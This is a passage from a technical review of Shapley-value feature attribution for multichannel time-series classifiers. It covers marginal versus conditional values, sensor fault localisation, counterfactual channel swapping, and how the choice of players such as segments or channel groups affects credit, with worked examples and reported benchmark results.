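The original paper on SHAP, the most widely used Shapley method for machine learning, defined $v$ as the conditional expectation, but its algorithm estimated the marginal one. According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all current packages still compute only marginal values, so a chart labelled "SHAP values" usually shows marginal ones. Many time-series tools use a third option, a single fixed replacement such as zeros. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cites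 a catalogue of four "Shapley values" that differ in this choice.

### Two sensors, one of them unused

The two sensors from above have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose a model ignores sensor 2 and outputs sensor 1's reading, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. When both sensors read 2, the model outputs 2. The average output is 0, so the two sensors' credits must add up to 2.

| Channels that keep their real values | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
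|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, where sensor 2 is known and sensor 1 is missing. The marginal version draws sensor 1 from all recordings, where it averages 0. The conditional version draws it from recordings in which sensor 2 reads 2, where it averages $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

Averaging what each sensor adds over the two orders of arrival gives, for the marginal version:

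$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(2-0)+(2-0)\big] = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(2-2)\big] = 0$$

For the conditional version:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(2-0)+(2-1.8)\big] = 1.1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1.8-0)+(2-2)\big] = 0.9$$

Both results are correct. The marginal values show how the model uses its inputs, and changing sensor 2 would never change the output. The conditional values show how much an observer can learn about the output from each reading. Someone who sees only sensor 2 can predict an output of 1.8, so sensor 2 gets nearly half the credit.

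A different model, $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, averages the two sensors. For the same recording, its marginal and conditional values are all 1. The two models therefore differ much more in their marginal values (2 and 0 against 1 and 1) than in their conditional values (1.1 and 0.9 against 1 and 1).

The conditional credit for sensor 2 can also be negative. If sensor 1 reads 2 and sensor 2 reads −2, the marginal values are still 2 and 0, but the conditional values are 2.9 and −0.9. Sensor 2's reading alone would lead us to expect a low output, and sensor 1 gets extra credit because the actual output is higher.

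### The dispute over which to use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values. Their example has two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1, and a function that returns only the first. When both inputs are 1, the unused one gets a conditional Shapley value of 1/4, half of the total credit, which they consider plainly wrong. They distinguish a property of the world from the number that enters the program. Two sensors may be related in complicated ways in the world, but inside the computer anyone can change one number and leave the other alone. Marginal values measure the effect of such a change on the output, and calculating them requires no knowledge of how the sensors affect each other.

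The usual objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. Jullum and colleagues argue that the model's output on such inputs has little practical relevance. Suppose we change the two-sensor model so that it returns $x_1$ when the sensors differ by less than 1.5 and returns 10 otherwise. Fewer than one real recording in a thousand has such a large difference, so in practice the output still depends only on sensor 1. But with zeros as replacement values, removing either sensor alone makes them differ by 2, so the model returns 10. The marginal Shapley values change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, while the conditional values change by less than 0.01.

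One defence of marginal values is that this model does use sensor 2, if only when the sensors disagree. Whether that matters depends on the application. If a cable can come loose or an attacker can tamper with a sensor, such disagreements will happen, and an auditor needs to know what the model does then. If the sensors always work, the model's behaviour during disagreements has no consequences, and the credits of 1 and 1 are misleading.

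A method that uses only realistic recordings can't always give zero credit to unused channels and still account for the model's output. Suppose two sensors always read exactly the same, and one model returns sensor 1 while another returns sensor 2. The two models give identical outputs on every recording that can occur, so a method that uses only realistic recordings must assign the same credits in both cases. If it gave zero to the unused sensor each time, both sensors would get zero and nothing would be left to account for the output.

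*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that keeps the marginal approach but uses only replacement values that leave the input close to real data. In the two-sensor example, when sensor 2 reads 2, this restriction allows sensor 1 only values near 2, so sensor 2 again gets credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they report experiments that support each side. In one, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one to see how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. This result was nearly guaranteed because, for a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages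 $\mu_i$, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the model's output falls when the feature is set to its average. Still, an applicant would want to know this amount.

In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response from them and trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it also assigned importance to relevant genes that the model had dropped. Marginal values also recovered more of the 40 genes when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated inputs.

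Marginal values are suitable for auditing a multichannel classifier, and conditional values for studying the disease. But even conditional values describe only the model's output.

Conditional credits also depend on which channels the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit although the model never used it, and the credit of the other features fell. In the two-sensor example, sensor 1 has a conditional value of 2 if it is the only channel included and 1.1 if sensor 2 is included too. A hospital that records an extra, unused lead could therefore change the credits of all the others without changing the classifier.

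This property can be useful when a model is not allowed to use a patient's sex but can infer it from other inputs. Conditional values can reveal this indirect dependence, while marginal values give sex no credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces much of the disagreement to whether such indirect influence should count, and finds serious problems with both kinds of value.

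### When one channel drives another

Neither version accounts for which sensor affects which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduces a third version that does. When a channel takes its real value, only the channels that causally depend on it change in response.

In the two-sensor example, the causal values depend on the direction of cause and effect. If sensor 2 measures a heater's power and sensor 1 the temperature of the room, setting sensor 2 to 2 raises sensor 1 to an average of 1.8, and the causal values equal the conditional ones, 1.1 and 0.9. If the roles are reversed, setting sensor 2 does not change sensor 1, and the causal values equal the marginal ones, 2 and 0. They are also 2 and 0 if the sensors are correlated only because both respond to the same hidden source. This is the case for ECG leads, which all measure one heart, because changing one lead's reading would not change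 the heart. For such channels, the causal version gives the marginal values and relies on the same unrealistic inputs.

A simpler option is to report both standard versions. The difference between them, −0.9 for sensor 1 and +0.9 for sensor 2, shows how much credit has moved between the sensors because of their correlation. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) develops this idea by splitting the Shapley value so that one explanation covers both the model and the dependence between its inputs.

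### Estimating conditional values

Marginal values require only a collection of recordings, while conditional values also require knowing how the missing channels behave given the kept ones, for every combination of channels. Jullum and colleagues describe two approaches. One estimates the distribution of the missing channels, draws samples from it and averages the classifier's outputs. The other trains a regression model to predict the classifier's output directly from the kept channels. Training a separate regression model for each combination of 12 leads would take 4,094 models, excluding the trivial cases in which no lead or every lead is missing.

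Sampling some of the combinations reduces the work. Jullum and colleagues report that an improved sampling scheme matched the accuracy of the standard one with 5% to 50% of the combinations. However, each sampled combination still requires a good estimate.

The simplest estimate assumes that all values are jointly normal. The average of the missing values is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}\mid x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

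where $\mu$ contains the means and $\Sigma$ the covariances. For two standardised sensors this reduces to the 0.9 × 2 used above. For ECGs with 12 leads of 450 points, $\Sigma$ has about 14.6 million distinct entries, far more than a collection of a few thousand recordings can pin down without further assumptions. The exact relation between leads I, II and III also means that $\Sigma_{SS}$ has no inverse when all three are in $S$, so the formula needs a workaround.

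Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *DynSHAP*, tested both versions on two networks that predict a patient's chance of survival from medical records collected over time, treating each feature in each time interval as a separate player. Their conditional version fills a missing value with a linear prediction from all features in the previous interval, plus random noise. The table gives the root mean squared error against known Shapley values on synthetic data with strong dependence over time (lower is better).

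| Filling | DySurv network | Dynamic-DeepHit network |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random attributions | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Conditional filling halved the error for one network and doubled it for the other, where by this measure it did no better than random attributions. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear relations in the data. They also warn that the linear assumption can create relations that do not exist or miss longer-range ones. The method also predicts each feature from the previous interval only, ignoring the other features' values at the same moment. If two sensors rise and fall together within an interval, the values it fills in can fail to preserve that correlation.

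Poor conditional estimates give credit to channels the model doesn't use and, like marginal values, may still produce unrealistic recordings. If the filled-in channels can't be checked against real ones, marginal values are usually the safer choice for explaining a model, provided the reader knows that strong correlations between channels may make them unreliable.

### Finding a faulty sensor

Engineers have proposed using Shapley values to identify which sensor in a system is faulty or under attack. This is a good test of how correlation affects credit, because there is a right answer. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026) compares two ways of deciding whether sensor 1 is faulty. One flags the sensor when its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. The other applies a threshold to $v(1)$, the score of a detector that uses only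 sensor 1. Both thresholds minimise the share of wrong decisions.

They assume a separate, ideal detector for every combination of sensors, so nothing needs filling in. Each detector computes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the readings are with and without a fault. For two sensors, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(1) + v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

If the sensors are independent, $v(1,2)=v(1)+v(2)$, so $\phi_1=v(1)$. Fang and Blum prove that the same holds for any number of independent sensors. The two tests then make identical decisions, so calculating the Shapley value wastes computation that grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

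The tests differ when the sensors are correlated. Fang and Blum consider two sensors whose readings are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. A fault adds a constant $A$ to sensor 1 in half the cases, while sensor 2 is always healthy. The Shapley test then amounts to comparing $(2-\rho^2)x_1-\rho x_2$ with a threshold. It uses sensor 2 to estimate what sensor 1 would be expected to read, which should help.

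They conclude that it helps when the correlation is close to 1 and does harm when it is close to −1. The second half of this conclusion is wrong. Reversing the sign of sensor 2's readings turns a correlation of −0.9 into 0.9 without adding or removing any information about sensor 1, so the error rate cannot depend on the sign. The proof goes astray by treating a coefficient as positive that their own formula makes negative when $\rho$ is negative. With $\Phi$ as the standard normal distribution function, their formula for the Shapley value gives these error rates:

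$$P_{\text{alone}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|A|}{2\sigma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{Shapley}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|A|}{2\sigma}\cdot\frac{2-\rho^2}{\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(4-3\rho^2)}}\right)$$

The correlation enters only as $\rho^2$, and the extra factor is greater than 1 whenever the correlation is nonzero. The next table compares the error rates from these formulas with the published simulation results for $\sigma=2$ and $A=1.5$.

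| Test for sensor 1 | From the formulas, $\rho=\pm0.9$ | Published, $\rho=0.9$ | Published, $\rho=-0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 alone | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Shapley value | 0.207 | 0.076 | 0.421 |
| Both sensors, $v(1,2)$ | 0.195 | | |

The published 0.076 can't be right either, since no test can have an error rate below 0.195 here. In this setting, the Shapley test does better than scoring sensor 1 alone, whatever the sign of the correlation. It still does slightly worse than $v(1,2)$, which is one of the terms used to calculate it.

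The Shapley test performs worse when the fault may be in the other sensor. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8, where only sensor 2 was faulty. As the fault grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the healthy sensor 1 approached one. Scoring sensor 1 alone kept the false-alarm rate constant and well below one half.

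The detectors in this earlier analysis measure how unusual the readings are, as the negative logarithm of their probability under normal operation. Apart from a constant, the Shapley value of sensor 1 is then

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{4\sigma^2}\left[x_1^2 + \frac{(x_1-\rho x_2)^2}{1-\rho^2}\right]$$

The second term measures how far sensor 1's reading is from the value predicted from sensor 2. When sensor 2 fails, that prediction becomes badly wrong, and the healthy sensor 1 receives part of the attribution because its reading doesn't match. For a large fault and a correlation of 0.8, the faulty sensor still receives about twice as much attribution as the healthy one, so ranking the sensors would usually put the faulty one first. The false alarms come from testing each sensor against a threshold separately.

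Correlation helps locate a fault if the other sensors are reliable, but it spreads the attribution across sensors if they are not. Anyone using such scores to decide which sensor to replace should compare the sensors with one another and also check each one alone.

### Swapping in whole channels from a real recording

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing credit by showing a modified recording that the classifier would label differently. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, CoMTE, for monitoring supercomputers, where one recording can have more than 800 channels. CoMTE might show, for example, that the classifier would no longer label a run as a memory leak if two particular channels had looked like those of a healthy run.

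CoMTE works as follows:

1. It finds training recordings that the classifier correctly assigns to the desired class and that are most similar to the recording in question. Each one is a candidate donor.
2. For a given donor, it tries replacing each channel with the donor's version and keeps the swap that raises the probability of the desired class most.
3. It repeats this with the remaining channels until the probability reaches 0.95.
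4. It does the same for the other donors and returns the best result, preferring explanations with no more than three swapped channels.

Finding the smallest set of swaps is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so the greedy search is a practical substitute. Ates and colleagues also describe a faster random search. Some set of swaps will always work if the classifier places the donor in the desired class with enough confidence, because swapping every channel produces the donor itself.

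Ates and colleagues say that using real recordings guarantees feasible and realistic time series, which is true of each channel separately. A swapped channel has a natural shape over its whole length and respects the physical limits of the machine. The swapped channels also match one another, because they come from a single donor, and so do the channels that stay. But swapping breaks the relation between a swapped channel and one that stays. With $k$ of $d$ channels swapped, this affects $k(d-k)$ pairs, so swapping three of 12 ECG leads affects 27 of the 66 pairs. If lead I comes from another patient while leads II and III stay, the rule that connects them fails, and the heartbeats may not line up in time. Choosing a similar donor reduces these mismatches but does not remove them.

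CoMTE therefore treats correlated channels much as the marginal version does. Suppose a classifier gives a positive label when sensor 1 is above 1. Both sensors read 2 in the recording being explained and 0 in the donor. Swapping sensor 1 alone changes the label, so the explanation correctly leaves out sensor 2, which the classifier doesn't use. But the swap produces a recording in which sensor 1 reads 0 and sensor 2 reads 2, a combination that would almost never occur.

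To test whether CoMTE finds channels the model uses, Ates and colleagues trained simple classifiers that relied on between five and nine known channels. Every channel in CoMTE's explanations was one of these, and SHAP did equally well. But CoMTE's explanations were much shorter. Its explanation for one memory leak used two channels, while SHAP gave non-zero values to 187 features. On average, the swaps that corrected one misclassified recording also corrected more than 40% of those with the same error.

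One case shows why it helps to take all the swapped channels from one donor. When a network-fault detector labelled a faulty run as healthy, CoMTE had to swap six network channels together to change the label. Some counted packets and others counted the smaller units that make up packets, so in real data the counts rise and fall together. Changing one kind of count without the other did not change the label. A method that filled in each channel independently would have been very unlikely to find this combination.

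Newer methods change less of the recording or generate new values. *M-CELS* (2024) learns a saliency map and replaces mainly the parts the map marks as important with values from a similar recording in another class. The changes are smaller, but the replaced stretch may not match the rest of its own channel or the other channels. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative network that produces all channels together, so it can learn how they relate. On radar recordings of gestures and on handwriting, it improved plausibility by 18.7% over earlier methods, and people found its explanations the easiest to interpret. Unlike a real donor's channels, though, generated channels may be ones that could never occur.

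## Choosing the units that share the credit: points, segments, channels or groups

Besides replacement values, a Shapley calculation needs a choice of players, the units that share the credit. This choice determines how long the calculation takes and how detailed the explanation can be. But even an exact Shapley value for every channel doesn't show how the channels work together.

### Why one number per channel is not enough

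Two channels, $a$ and $b$, are each on (1) or off (0). The "either" model outputs 1 if at least one channel is on, and the "both" model outputs 1 only if both are on. Both channels are on in the recording to explain. The replacement value is 0.

| Channels that keep their real values | Score of "either" | Score of "both" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |

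Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the Shapley value of $a$:

$$\phi_a^{\text{either}} = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big] = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_a^{\text{both}} = \tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-0)\big] = \tfrac12$$

The same calculation gives $b$ one half in each model. If the channels were two ECG leads, a cardiologist could not tell from these values whether one abnormal lead would have been enough for the diagnosis.

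Ablation gives different results for the two models. Removing one channel from "either" leaves the score at 1, so each channel gets 0. Removing one channel from "both" lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each channel gets 1. But these numbers are ambiguous too. A model that always outputs 1 also gives 0 and 0, and the model $a+b$, in which the channels don't interact, also gives 1 and 1.

The interaction measure $I$ introduced earlier tells "either" and "both" apart:

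$$I^{\text{either}} = 1-1-1+0 = -1, \qquad I^{\text{both}} = 1-0-0+0 = 1$$

A negative $I$ means that the channels duplicate each other, and a positive $I$ means that they contribute more together than separately. With only two channels, subtracting a channel's Shapley value from its ablation credit gives exactly $I/2$, so these two scores are enough to calculate the interaction. With more channels, the difference combines all of a channel's interactions, and positive and negative ones can cancel.

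*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) turns such examples into test data by combining AND gates ("both"), OR gates ("either") and XOR gates (exactly one input on) with inputs that carry no information. The smallest dataset contains all 256 combinations of eight binary inputs, so the inputs are independent and any difficulty comes from the logic, not from correlation. One requirement is that relevant inputs score higher than uninformative ones. Ablation with zeros fails it on an OR gate with both inputs on, because each input scores 0. A follow-up, *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025), also examines attributions for pairs of inputs.

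For more than two players, the interaction of a pair depends on which other players are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over the possibilities. In the form that *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives, with $p$ players in the set $N$, it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{(p-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big]$$

An exact Shapley calculation for 12 channels already produces all 4,096 scores in this formula, so the 66 pair values require no extra classifier runs. The ECG's 5,400 cells would form about 14.6 million pairs, too many to calculate or read.

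Pair values can be zero even when channels interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three channels are on and 0 otherwise, and all three are on in the input being explained. If the third channel takes its replacement value, the output is 1 only when both of the others are on, so their interaction is 1. If the third channel keeps its real value, the output is 1 when either of the others is on, so their interaction is −1. The average is 0, and the same is true of every pair. Each channel has a Shapley value of one third. A model that averages the three channels has the same pair values and Shapley values. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) shows that the pair values are also zero for majority votes over more channels.

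The Shapley values and pair values also don't add up to the model's output, a drawback that *Faith-Shap* (2022) discusses. For "either", they add up to ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, although the output is 1. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids this by giving each channel only the output it produces alone and assigning the rest to pairs. For "either", each channel gets 1 and the pair gets −1. For "both", each channel gets 0 and the pair gets 1. These values are easier to read because they show directly whether one channel would have been enough.

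### How the choice of player affects the cost

A coalition is a set of players that keep their real values, so $p$ players form $2^p$ possible coalitions. The table compares several kinds of player for an ECG with 12 leads and 450 time points. The last column gives the number of classifier runs that Shapley value sampling needs for one random order.

| Player | Number of players | Coalitions | Runs per order |
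|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 5,400 | $2^{5400}$ | 5,401 |
| Time point across all leads | 450 | $2^{450}$ | 451 |
| Segment of one lead, 10 per lead | 120 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | 121 |
| Group of leads over a segment, 8 groups with 4 segments each | 32 | 4.3 billion | 33 |
| Whole lead | 12 | 4,096 | 13 |

Only whole leads allow an exact calculation here, but they give no information about timing. Players that cover all leads at one time point don't distinguish between leads. Segments of single leads and groups of leads over a segment keep some information about both timing and leads.

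Merging players can also change the credit of players outside the group. If a model outputs 1 only when channels $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all on, each channel gets one third of the credit. If $a$ and $b$ are merged into a single player, the two remaining players are both required and get one half each. The credit of $c$ therefore rises from one third to one half, although the model and the recording are the same.

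Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. These conditions rarely hold for real classifiers. In simulations with linear models, using conditional Shapley values, the group's value and the sum of its members' values differed more as the correlation between features grew. They suggest explaining the same prediction with several different groupings. If a channel looks important under only one grouping, its credit depends heavily on how the analyst drew the groups.

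### Cutting each channel into chunks

Serramazza and colleagues tested how much larger players help, using the synthetic task in which the label depends on the sum of two frequencies. Each recording has eight channels of 500 points, or 4,000 cells. The two relevant waves occupy the same 100 consecutive points in two randomly chosen channels, so 5% of the cells carry the signal. Some of the other channels contain square waves unrelated to the label.

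They trained the classifiers on the full recordings. For the explanations, they divided each channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal chunks and treated each chunk as one player, which reduced the number of players from 4,000 to between 40 and 160. Every cell received the attribution of its chunk. The table shows average precision, an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, against the known locations of the waves. The chunk results are averages over the four chunk counts. Random attributions score 0.052.

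| Classifier and method | Precision, cells | Precision, chunks | Time, cells | Time, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniRocket, Shapley sampling | 0.088 | 0.477 | 17 h | 20.2 min |
| MiniRocket, ablation | 0.186 | 0.465 | 42 min | 51 s |
| ConvTran, Shapley sampling | 0.194 | 0.457 | 6.3 h | 7.3 min |
| ConvTran, ablation | 0.370 | 0.464 | 12 min | 14 s |
| ResNet, Shapley sampling | 0.175 | 0.544 | 27 min | 31.6 s |
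| ResNet, ablation | 0.168 | 0.401 | 58 s | 1.2 s |

Chunking made every method in the table faster and more accurate. Shapley sampling on MiniRocket improved the most, from barely better than random to 0.477. Simple ablation came close to that score in 51 seconds.

Serramazza and colleagues attribute the poor cell-level results to the large number of attributions. The likely reason is that replacing one point of a 100-point wave changes the classifier's score so little that random variation between sampled orders hides the effect, whereas replacing 50 points removes half the wave.

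Chunks also limit how precise a map can be. With five chunks per channel, each chunk is 100 points long, and a 100-point wave usually overlaps two of them. Marking both gives a precision of 50%. With 20 chunks of 25 points, the wave overlaps at most five, so marking all of them gives at least 80%. Yet in the three examples that Serramazza and colleagues break down by chunk count, the highest perturbation score came with 10 or 15 chunks, not with the finest chunks.

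They also tried chunks that spanned all eight channels and report that these "gave poor results", but they give no figures. Such chunks could not have done well on this task because the signal occupies only two of the eight channels. A map that marks all eight has a precision of at most 25%, even if its timing is perfect.

On real recordings, which could be scored only with perturbation tests, chunking raised Shapley sampling's score for some classifiers and lowered it for others. The large gain in precision on synthetic data may therefore be partly due to the signal's shape, an unbroken block of 100 points.

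*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) later compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments, using five datasets and four classifiers. Seven look for natural breaks in the data. The eighth cuts the series into equal lengths, which takes almost no computation and in most cases worked as well as the others or better. The number of segments mattered more than the method used to divide the series.

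When segments differ in length, Papadeas and colleagues recommend dividing each segment's credit by its number of points. If a segment of 100 points has a credit of 0.5 and one of 10 points has 0.2, copying the credit to every point ranks the long segment first. Dividing gives each point 0.005 in the long segment and 0.02 in the short one, so the short segment ranks first. The points' credits then also add up to the segment's credit. The correction raised the perturbation scores in most cases, particularly for methods that produce very uneven segments.

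### GroupSegment-SHAP

If a pattern runs through several channels, dividing each channel into segments separately splits the pattern among several players. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) instead uses blocks as players, each covering a group of channels over a stretch of time. The method has four steps.

**1. Group the channels.** For each pair of channels, the method measures statistical dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It takes up to 3,000 readings from the training data and builds a table $K_d$ for each channel $d$. An entry of the table is close to 1 if two readings of that channel are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. Then

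$$\text{HSIC}(d,d') = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}\big(HK_dHK_{d'}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of readings and the matrix $H$ subtracts averages from the tables. The trace multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is large if moments with similar readings in one channel also tend to have similar readings in the other. Unlike ordinary correlation, HSIC can detect curved relations, such as one channel being the square of another. A clustering algorithm then divides the channels into groups with strong dependence inside each group, and chooses the number of groups from the data. The groups stay the same for all recordings.

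**2. Cut the time axis.** For each group, the method tries every split point in the recording and compares the readings on the left, $x$, with those on the right, $y$, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean}\,k(x,x') + \text{mean}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(x,y)$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity of two readings. The MMD is large when readings resemble others on their own side of the cut more than those on the opposite side. The method accepts a cut if the MMD exceeds a threshold set by randomly shuffling the readings, and then searches each side in the same way. Neighbouring points in a smooth signal resemble each other, and shuffling destroys this resemblance, so the test probably accepts too many cuts. A minimum segment length and a maximum number of segments limit how many it can accept.

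The third step forms the players, each of which is one group of channels over one of that group's segments. Different groups can be cut at different times, but every cell belongs to exactly one player.

**4. Assigning the credit.** The method estimates each player's Shapley value from random orderings of the players and replaces missing cells with the channel's mean. To compare the results with those of other methods, Kim and Park divide each player's credit equally among its cells.

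On PTB-XL, a collection of ECGs with 12 leads and 1,000 time points per lead, this reduces 12,000 cells to an average of 32 players. The groups are {I}, {aVL}, {V1}, {V6}, {II, aVR}, {III, aVF}, {V2, V3} and {V4, V5}. The pairs of neighbouring chest leads are plausible. But leads I, II and III are in three different groups even though they are exactly related, so replacing the block that contains lead I still breaks that relation. HSIC can miss a relation among three channels because it compares only two at a time.

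### How well the groups work

Kim and Park tested the method on two classification tasks and two forecasting tasks. One classification task was to tell normal ECGs from abnormal ones in PTB-XL, and the other was to recognise six activities from nine motion channels of a smartphone (HAR). The classifiers were LSTMs that read the series in both directions, with accuracies of 0.757 on PTB-XL and 0.874 on HAR. Kim and Park replaced the highest-ranked cells step by step and measured how much the classifier's loss rose. The table gives the area under the curve of that rise, where higher is better.

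| Method | Player | HAR | PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Cell | 0.523 | 0.066 |
| TimeSHAP | Time step | 2.294 | 0.098 |
| WindowSHAP | Fixed window | 1.912 | 0.087 |
| TSHAP | Sliding window | 3.089 | 0.087 |
| SequenceSHAP | Subsequence | 3.453 | 0.132 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Group over a segment | 3.955 | 0.171 |

GroupSegment-SHAP also came first on both forecasting tasks, and again when Kim and Park replaced the LSTM with a transformer or with Mamba, another kind of sequence network. Its lead was sometimes small. With Mamba on PTB-XL, for instance, it scored 1.287 and SequenceSHAP scored 1.257.

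The comparison with KernelSHAP is weak evidence about how well cells work as players, because Kim and Park gave all methods the same sampling budget. A budget that suits 32 players is far too small to estimate 12,000 separate values.

Redundancy may also explain part of the advantage. In the "either" model, removing one channel changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. If a map gives correlated channels the same rank, the test removes them together, so the loss rises sooner. This is a strength of grouping, but it also means a high score doesn't show that every channel in the block mattered.

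A comparison of different groupings provides better evidence that the choice of groups matters:

| Grouping | HAR | PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 3.225 | 0.128 |
| Ordinary correlation | 2.714 | 0.119 |
| None, each channel separate | 2.053 | 0.110 |
| Random groups | 1.680 | 0.087 |

Random groups did worse than separate channels, so having fewer players was not enough to improve the scores. On the ECGs, HSIC was only slightly better than ordinary correlation. The HSIC scores in this test are also lower than those of GroupSegment-SHAP in the main comparison (0.128 against 0.171 on PTB-XL). That gap is larger than GroupSegment-SHAP's lead over SequenceSHAP there, so small differences in this test deserve little weight.

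Kim and Park varied the grouping and the cuts separately on one task, forecasting the load of an electrical transformer from seven channels. The fixed cuts produced the same number of segments as the MMD cuts.

| Channels | MMD cuts | Fixed cuts |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC groups | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Separate channels | 18.15 | 20.79 |

MMD cuts helped when channels were grouped and hurt when they were separate. The second result fits Papadeas and colleagues' finding that equal segments are hard to beat. There is little reason to search for natural breaks when a method keeps channels separate.

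Kim and Park also planted signals in synthetic recordings with 12 channels and 100 steps. They measured the overlap between the highest-ranked cells and the planted cells as the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in either. GroupSegment-SHAP scored 0.403 on average and SequenceSHAP scored 0.324. Kim and Park acknowledge that planting signals as groups of channels over segments may favour their method.

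Fixed groups could be a problem if the way channels depend on each other changes over time. In another synthetic test, recalculating the groups within each segment raised the overlap only from 0.531 to 0.545, an increase smaller than the variation between runs, and took 1.7 times as long. The speed of each method depends on the data. With 50 random orders, GroupSegment-SHAP took 2.4 seconds per ECG, compared with 29.7 seconds for TimeSHAP and 0.25 seconds for WindowSHAP at the same setting.

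### What a single score for a group hides

A group's score does not show which of its channels mattered. A high score for {V2, V3} may come from V2, V3 or both. Dividing the credit equally among the channels makes the map look more detailed than it is. The two correlated sensors in the earlier example have marginal Shapley values of 2 and 0, because the model ignores sensor 2. As a group they get 2, so dividing that equally gives each sensor 1.

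Opposite effects can cancel when channels are grouped. Suppose the score is $3a-3b+c$, all three channels are 1 and the replacement values are 0. Separately, the channels get credits of 3, −3 and 1. If $a$ and $b$ form a group, the group gets 0 and looks irrelevant, while $c$, which has the weakest effect of the three, ranks first.

Grouping also hides the interaction inside the group. The pair $a$ and $b$ gets a score of 1 in both the "either" model and the "both" model, so even pair values between groups can't distinguish the two models. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier will still work after one sensor fails, but not to a reader who cares only about the joint pattern.

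HSIC groups channels that are related in the data, which may not be the ones the model combines. *Shapley Sets* (2023) groups inputs by their interactions in the model. For the score $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with every input at 1 and replacement values of 0, each input has a Shapley value of 1. *Shapley Sets* keeps $x_1$ separate and puts $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, so the groups get credits of 1 and 2. The groups don't interact, so each group's credit is the amount it adds to the score on its own. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are strongly correlated, HSIC might group them and separate $x_2$ from $x_3$, even though the model multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$. But grouping by interaction may be of little use for a deep network that mixes all its channels, because every channel could end up in the same group.

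One compromise is to score the groups first, then split the highest-scoring ones into their channels and recalculate. Splitting a two-channel block adds only one player, and the pair value of the two channels then shows whether they duplicate or complement each other. If a group's channels might have opposite effects, the group needs checking even when its score is near zero.

### Concepts and frequencies as units

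All these players are blocks of the channel-by-time table, and some properties of a signal don't fit into a block. A slow upward trend, for example, runs through the whole recording. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, use such properties, which they call concepts, as players. They break a signal down as follows:

$$y = \text{trend} + \text{bias} + \text{scale} \times (\text{low frequency} + \text{variance} \times \text{high frequency})$$

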